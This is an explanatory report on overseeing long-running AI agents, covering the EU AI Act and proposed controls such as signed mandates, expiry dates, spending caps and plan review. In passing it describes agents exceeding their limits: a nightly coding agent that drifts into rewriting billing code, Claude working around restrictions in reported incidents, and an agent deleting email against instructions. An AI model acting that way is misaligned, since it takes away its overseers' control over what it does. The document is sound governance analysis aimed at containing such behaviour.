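Two calls that share a long stretch of text probably belong to the same run. Calls can't be linked this way after the harness replaces the history with a summary, a subagent starts with a fresh context, or a nightly job starts a new session. One account may serve hundreds of agents, and one agent may use several accounts or switch between rival companies' models. Some customers also require the provider to keep no data, as METR does when it runs its private tasks on openly available models.

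In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analysed single tool calls from customers who built their own agents, because it had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. If such a customer changes a nightly job to an hourly one, Anthropic receives more calls, which could equally come from 24 agents or from one person making more requests than usual.

Providers see far more when they run the harness themselves, as OpenAI does with dots and Anthropic does with scheduled tasks. They hold the schedule, the connected accounts and often the memory, so they could detect that an agent's job had grown. But a company that wants to avoid this scrutiny, or wants to keep its data private, can build its own agent on the same model. Anthropic's risk report reflects some of this difference. It includes a detailed appendix on how Anthropic monitors its internal use. It rates catastrophic harm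 from customers' use as less likely, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act classifies others as high-risk mainly by what people will use them for, and it lists areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure.

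How the Act treats a system therefore depends on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of the intended purpose. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

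A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed. It triggers a new assessment. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes the provider specified in advance. This exception matters for agents with memory, because a provider can specify that an agent will keep notes but can hardly specify what they will contain after a year. A note may lead the agent to stop asking for approval.

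Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not require a person to approve every action.

The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind these agents, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Under the original 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but that date may not hold. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August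 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When the user widens the job

Suppose a small company uses a general agent to file incoming job applications by vacancy. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act exempts systems that only perform "a narrow procedural task" and pose no significant risk. Filing documents is a fair example of such a task. A few weeks later, a manager adds "and flag the strongest candidates" to the agent's instructions. The agent now evaluates people for jobs, which is a high-risk use.

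Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. This rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. The original supplier normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do with a line in its terms. A company of ten people could therefore become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment by typing one sentence into a settings page, and it may well not realize this.

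The coding agent changed far more than the filing agent on most of the six dimensions of scope, but it never became high-risk because maintaining ordinary business software isn't a listed use. Its changes don't count as a "substantial modification" either, because those are measured against a system's original assessment, and nobody had to assess this one.

OpenAI sells a dot to "handle everything", so giving it a new chore would not change its purpose. A regulator could argue that this advertising includes high-risk uses, so OpenAI should have met the high-risk rules before launch. OpenAI would presumably point to terms that exclude those uses. Either way, people who use a dot only for personal matters have no duties as deployers.

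### Does the Act already cover standing agents?

Legislators wrote Article 14 broadly, tying oversight to a system's autonomy without prescribing a method. On that basis, Baum and colleagues argue that a person can satisfy it by deciding beforehand which rules an agent must follow and when it must stop and ask, then inspecting the results and revising the rules. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the outcome. Automation makes monitoring harder, so more of the supervision has to happen before and after the work. Baum and colleagues describe their approach only as "arguably in line with" the article, and it is hard to claim much more without a court ruling.

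The duties on general-purpose models offer further support, because they don't depend on an intended purpose. Providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Act lists autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for identifying these models. A regulator could use these duties to ask how a company's models behave in long-running agents. The company could answer well for agents it hosts, but much less well for those it sees only as separate API calls.

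Baum and colleagues also supply part of the opposing case. They point out that the usual models of human oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can step in, but an agent takes many small actions that may each be harmless and still add up to severe harm. Safin and Balta make a similar point about public bodies, which give approvals at intervals and have compliance staff in separate units, while an agent works continuously and across departments. They add that governance research identifies the legal constraints but doesn't specify which combinations of autonomy and access are acceptable under them.

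These positions conflict less than they seem to. The first is convincing for an agent that does high-risk work, where the Act requires oversight and leaves room to design it sensibly. The gap is that a change of use can move an agent into that category immediately, but longer duration, wider access, more discretion and a growing memory can't do so by themselves. Even if every one of those changes to the agent that rewrote the billing code had been reviewed under the Act's definitions, the agent would still have counted as the same low-risk product that the developer set up to fix one bug a night.

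## Ways to keep a standing mandate within limits

Since the AI Act gave nobody a reason to reassess the nightly agent as its job grew, any limit on it had to come from the developer, her employer or the companies that supplied the software. Most of the limits that researchers and companies have proposed are meant to replace something that came automatically with a short task, such as a person at the keyboard, a result to check, access that ended with the job, a natural stopping point, or somebody who remembered that the agent existed.

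### Deciding before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues developed "anticipatory oversight" for agents whose principals can't watch them. The conditions that the principal sets beforehand, and revises after inspecting the work, form a "normative agenda" with four parts:

- Purposes tell the agent what to pursue and which purpose takes priority in a conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries list the actions, data and people that are off limits.
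- Considerations are values and duties to weigh when no rule settles the case.
- Escalation triggers, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar situation, tell the agent when to return a decision to a person.

The Secretary Agent example shows why the agenda needs considerations as well as rules. Over a week, the agent declines many of a researcher's meetings, each for a decent reason. Most of the refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal breaks a rule, but the researcher takes mentoring seriously and would object to the pattern. She notices it only when she reads the week's decisions together, and then adds mentoring to the agenda.

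An agenda also needs mechanisms that keep the agent within it. Baum and colleagues want training that makes the model responsive to the agenda, limits built into the agent's software, and outside controls such as sandboxes, network restrictions and monitors that call in a person. OpenClaw's standing orders already contain most of an agenda's parts, but a file of instructions works only as far as the model follows it. For example, no other mechanism enforced Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting email.

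Escalation triggers are similarly weak if the agent has to apply them itself. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which pause the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is, from escalation, in which the agent decides that it has reached its limit. They recommend checkpoints for steps that designers know in advance will need review, and escalation where the agent's reliability varies unpredictably. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude often worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so escalation alone is a poor safeguard for anything serious.

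Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if the paperwork doesn't change how the agent behaves. Their method also takes regular time and attention, which a principal without support may not have. They would postpone high-risk deployments rather than relax the method's requirements if current systems can't meet them. Their account covers a single human principal, so it needs further work before it applies to a company whose staff share an agent.

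### The mandate as a governed record

By September, the nightly agent's authority was spread across a saved prompt, a list of connectors, an allow-rule and possibly some notes, so nobody could read it in one place. Ferreira proposes storing the mandate as a single object, separate from the agent's goals and learned preferences, with a version history, a record of its source, an expiry date and a way to revoke it.

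Under Ferreira's proposal, only the principal's explicit approval can widen the agent's authority. The agent can learn to do its job better, but it "may not learn its way out of" its bounds. For example, a saved note saying that edits outside the test folder are fine would not authorize those edits. Ferreira wants limits on what the agent may perceive and do to be enforced from outside the learned model, and requires an identifiable owner who can shut the agent down.

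Ferreira also addresses agents that stay within their authority but do more than anyone wanted. Let sat(*b*) measure how well an action *b* meets the requirements, and let *c*(*b*) be its footprint, meaning the changes it makes, the resources it uses, how hard it is to undo and the burden it leaves behind. The value *V* that the agent assigns to its options must then satisfy this rule:

if sat(*b*) ≥ sat_min, sat(*b*′) ≥ sat_min and *c*(*b*) ≤ *c*(*b*′), then *V*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*′)

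The agent should never prefer the larger of two adequate actions. If a two-line edit corrects a wrong date, the agent has no reason to reorganise all the code that handles dates. The rule suits a bug with a test, because the test defines "adequate" clearly. To apply the rule to "keep this codebase healthy", somebody would first have to decide what counts as healthy enough.

This approach is weakest at the start, when the agent translates the principal's words into a mandate. If the agent misreads them, the controls will keep it within the wrong mandate. Ferreira lists this as an open problem.

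*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar record, the "Agent Workforce Mandate", which a legally responsible person or company would sign. The mandate sets out the agent's permitted scope, a route for escalation and an authorised way to decommission the agent. Part of it must be machine-readable so that it can be used to block an action as it happens.

*Mandato* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against a digitally signed mandate, and blocks any call the mandate doesn't expressly allow. The software is still being built, and its developers have published a plan for evaluating it but no results.

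### Limits on access and action

If an agent is granted access separately for each run, that access ends with the run, so a forgotten agent has no lasting credentials to misuse. ChatGPT agent works roughly this way when a task requires a login, pausing to ask the user to take over the browser. Otherwise, much of the work of limiting access falls to the user. OpenAI's help page for the product advises people to enable only the apps needed for the current task and to avoid prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." That advice is hard to apply to dots, which OpenAI describes as agents that "take on ongoing responsibility", because they may have no single current task.

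An agent that runs at 2 a.m. needs software to issue its credentials, and someone still has to decide what each run can access. Granting access one run at a time also does not prevent misuse during a run.

Read-only background work lets an agent look for problems without the power to act on them. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) describes how one tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved. The tester had one clear decision to make about something easy to check. Read-only access still doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can also post messages.

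Software can reliably enforce limits on spending and the number of actions because it only has to count. Claude Code has caps on scheduled runs and subagents, and developers can add a spending limit. These caps are a poor measure of harm, though, since deleting a database may cost a fraction of a cent. An agent limited to $5 a night can also spend $1,825 in a year, so a standing mandate needs a limit for the longer period as well as for each run.

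Companies can combine these measures. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists sandboxing, automatic review, agent identities and monitoring among the measures OpenAI uses to run such agents internally. Giving the agent its own identity would help with Claude Code's scheduled runs, where everything the agent does appears under the developer's name.

### Plans and activity views

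If an agent never produces a final result to review, a person can review its plans. Claude Code can present a plan for approval, and users reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts. A plan lets the user decide on many small steps at once, with some context for the decision.

However, the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell et al.) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Someone who has approved a sensible plan may check the work less carefully. Software could reduce this risk by comparing the files the agent changed with those named in the plan.

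According to Ortiz, the activity view that OpenAI announced for dots on 2 December lets users monitor, stop or redirect background tasks. This could have helped Yue, who had to run to another computer to stop her agent. But an activity view helps only while somebody is looking at it, and stopping a task doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### Expiry dates and named owners

Expiry is the simplest remedy for agents that people forget. Claude Code's recurring loops end after seven days, whether or not anyone remembers them. If an owner is equally likely to forget an agent at any point in its term, the forgotten agent will keep running for half the term on average, which is three and a half days for a weekly term and 45 days for a 90-day term.

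With weekly terms, people would probably click through renewals as they do permission prompts. A team with 30 agents would have to make more than 1,500 renewal decisions a year, compared with about 120 under 90-day terms. A renewal is more useful if it shows every connector, rule and instruction added since the last one, because the reviewer then has to look at all the changes together. Some agents also need a warning before they expire, because an agent that watches for server failures may do more harm by stopping silently than a forgotten agent does by continuing to run.

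An inventory lists an organisation's agents and the owner to ask about each one. Organisations set the permissions and controls for OpenAI's workspace agents, and administrators can inspect and suspend them. These controls cover only agents on that platform, and an agent on an employee's laptop may never appear in the inventory. The owner's name also goes out of date unless the organisation updates it when people change jobs.

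Baum and colleagues reasonably argue that an owner must answer for harm within their role, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The owner has to explain what they authorised and why, but deserves blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. The developer whose old agent rewrote the billing code would owe her colleagues an explanation, but she might not deserve blame.

### Helping people stay alert

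Most of these measures still need an attentive person at some point. Mitchell and colleagues collect ways to keep overseers able to do the job, many of them from research on other kinds of automation. Some deliberately make approval take more effort. A reviewer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at a high-stakes step.

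Other measures help people regain awareness of what the agent is doing. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge fragments. Organisations can also rotate overseers between tasks, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would bar people who benefit when the agent's work is approved from overseeing it. That would rule out the nightly agent's owner if her manager judges her by the number of open bugs.

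They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. A reviewer who missed one could take a break or be retrained. Anthropic's experiment tested people in the same way with dangerous commands, and they approved most of them. A company that did this routinely would learn how well its reviewers were doing, but it would also be monitoring them, and managers might use the results in performance reviews.

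Two of the proposals are new. One would track whether reviewers stop asking for information as the stakes rise, and the other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. People may resist friction, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Rotation also doesn't help someone with a dot at home much, because they have nobody to rotate with.

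### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues take a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Drawing on research and product descriptions, they considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They expect it to increase both benefits and risks for efficiency, and to increase risks for safety, privacy and security. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

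In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over an AI with general human-level abilities. They are responding to proponents of full autonomy who say that it would help scientists understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could offset human error.

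A more practical objection to fixed approval rules is that they add friction without improving safety. Anthropic argues this about requiring a person to approve every action, and its experiment with testers supports the claim. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that reviewing every action an agent takes would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

This is a strong objection to approving every action, but Mitchell and colleagues ask instead for reliable overrides, clear boundaries and ways to verify that an agent stays within them. The people who caught the false alarm had independent evidence to compare, whereas a developer answering a permission prompt often has little beyond the agent's own request. Prompting before every command mostly adds clicks, but a fixed checkpoint before a payment or a software release could well add safety if the reviewer has separate information.

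Their definition also allows considerable autonomy. A coding agent that works all night in a sandbox it can't alter isn't fully autonomous in their sense. Audel, the Headlong agent that could modify its own scaffolding, comes much closer to full autonomy. In practice, their position is close to Ferreira's demand that an agent have hard limits it can't change.

### Which measures have been tested

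| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automated check of each action | Tested: Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands |
| Restoring limits after compaction | Tested: violations fell to zero in Chen's experiment |
| Permission rules written by users | Tested in a simulation: people mostly chose "ask", then approved many actions that went too far |
| Review of plans | Usage records: users reject plans far more often than prompts, but this doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch |
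| Expiry, read-only background work, spending limits, activity views | In products, which shows that companies can build them but not how much harm they prevent |
| Inventories with named owners | Surveys of how many organisations lose track of agents, not of whether inventories help |
| Friction, breaks and rotation | Proposed for agents, with support from research on other automation |
| Anticipatory oversight and the governed mandate | Proposed: Baum and colleagues and Ferreira ran no experiments |

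Some untested measures need less evidence than others. Expired credentials can't open an account if the software works, so the open question is how often this prevents harm. The effects of friction and rotation depend on how people behave, which is much harder to predict.

### The nightly bug fix as a bounded mandate

The developer's original instruction was "Every night, take the top bug and open a proposed fix." The table below shows a bounded version with illustrative figures. The last column matters most, because a limit that only the model enforces holds only if the model complies.

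| Field | Entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Each weeknight, fix the top-ranked bug and open a draft pull request | A script picks the bug, and a developer reviews the fix |
| Exclusions | Don't change billing, login or shared settings; don't delete or skip tests; report other faults without fixing them | Software rejects changes to the listed folders; the rest depends on the model and the reviewer |
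| Access | One repository and read-only use of the bug tracker | Credentials that expire after each run |
| Limits per run | One bug, ten files, 90 minutes, $10, no subagents | The harness |
| Limits per month | 23 runs and $150 | The harness |
| Reasons to stop | The agent can't reproduce the bug, needs an excluded folder, or meets a login, fee or refusal; reviewers reject three fixes in a row | Software for folders and rejected fixes, the model for the rest |
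| Owner | A named developer and a deputy | Staff records: the agent pauses if the owner changes teams |
| Expiry | 90 days, unless the owner reads a list of changes and five transcripts, then renews | The scheduler |

The monthly spending limit is deliberately lower than 23 times the nightly limit. An agent that spends its full $10 every night reaches the monthly limit after 15 runs, which gives the owner a reason to ask why the work on bugs has become so expensive.

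The next table applies this mandate to the changes that made the original agent much broader, and to a few others that could happen to any standing agent.

| Change | Effect of the bounded mandate |
|---|---|
| April: the developer connects live error reports | Blocked until she amends the access list |
| June: she allows every Python command | Partly contained, because a program can use only that run's credentials |
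| August: she adds "and fix anything else you notice" | Conflicts with the purpose, so she has to amend the mandate |
| October: she moves to another team | The agent pauses |
| December: the agent rewrites billing code | Blocked in the billing folder, but not in other code that affects invoices |
| The agent saves a one-time approval as a rule | Can't open a blocked folder, but may affect choices elsewhere |
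| The team starts listing large redesigns as bugs | Missed, unless the work exceeds a limit |
| The supplier replaces the model | Missed, because no field names the model |
| Reviewers accept fixes without reading them | Missed |

An expiry date serves as a backup if the staff records fail. If the developer had set up the mandate on 1 March and renewed it on each due date, it would have lapsed on 26 November, before the agent reached the billing code.

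The team could close one gap by naming the model in the mandate and requiring new tests before another model replaces it. The change in what counts as a bug is harder to catch because the mandate's wording stays the same while the work it covers grows. Someone would have to compare this month's fixes with those from March, much as the researcher had to look at a week's declined meetings as a group.

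These limits also make the agent less useful. It will leave some easy faults unfixed and stop on nights when a person would have worked around the problem. "Keep this codebase healthy" won't fit in the form. A team could divide it into separate mandates for bugs, outdated libraries and slow pages, but then somebody has to consider what all those agents can do together. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a master mandate for organisations with several agents.

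The developer can still amend any field, and if she works alone, an amendment may take no longer than the original changes did. A team can require a second person to approve amendments, ideally someone who doesn't benefit from a shorter bug list. By September, that person would have had two requests to review, one for the error reports and one for "fix anything else you notice", whereas a single large job can produce hundreds of permission prompts.
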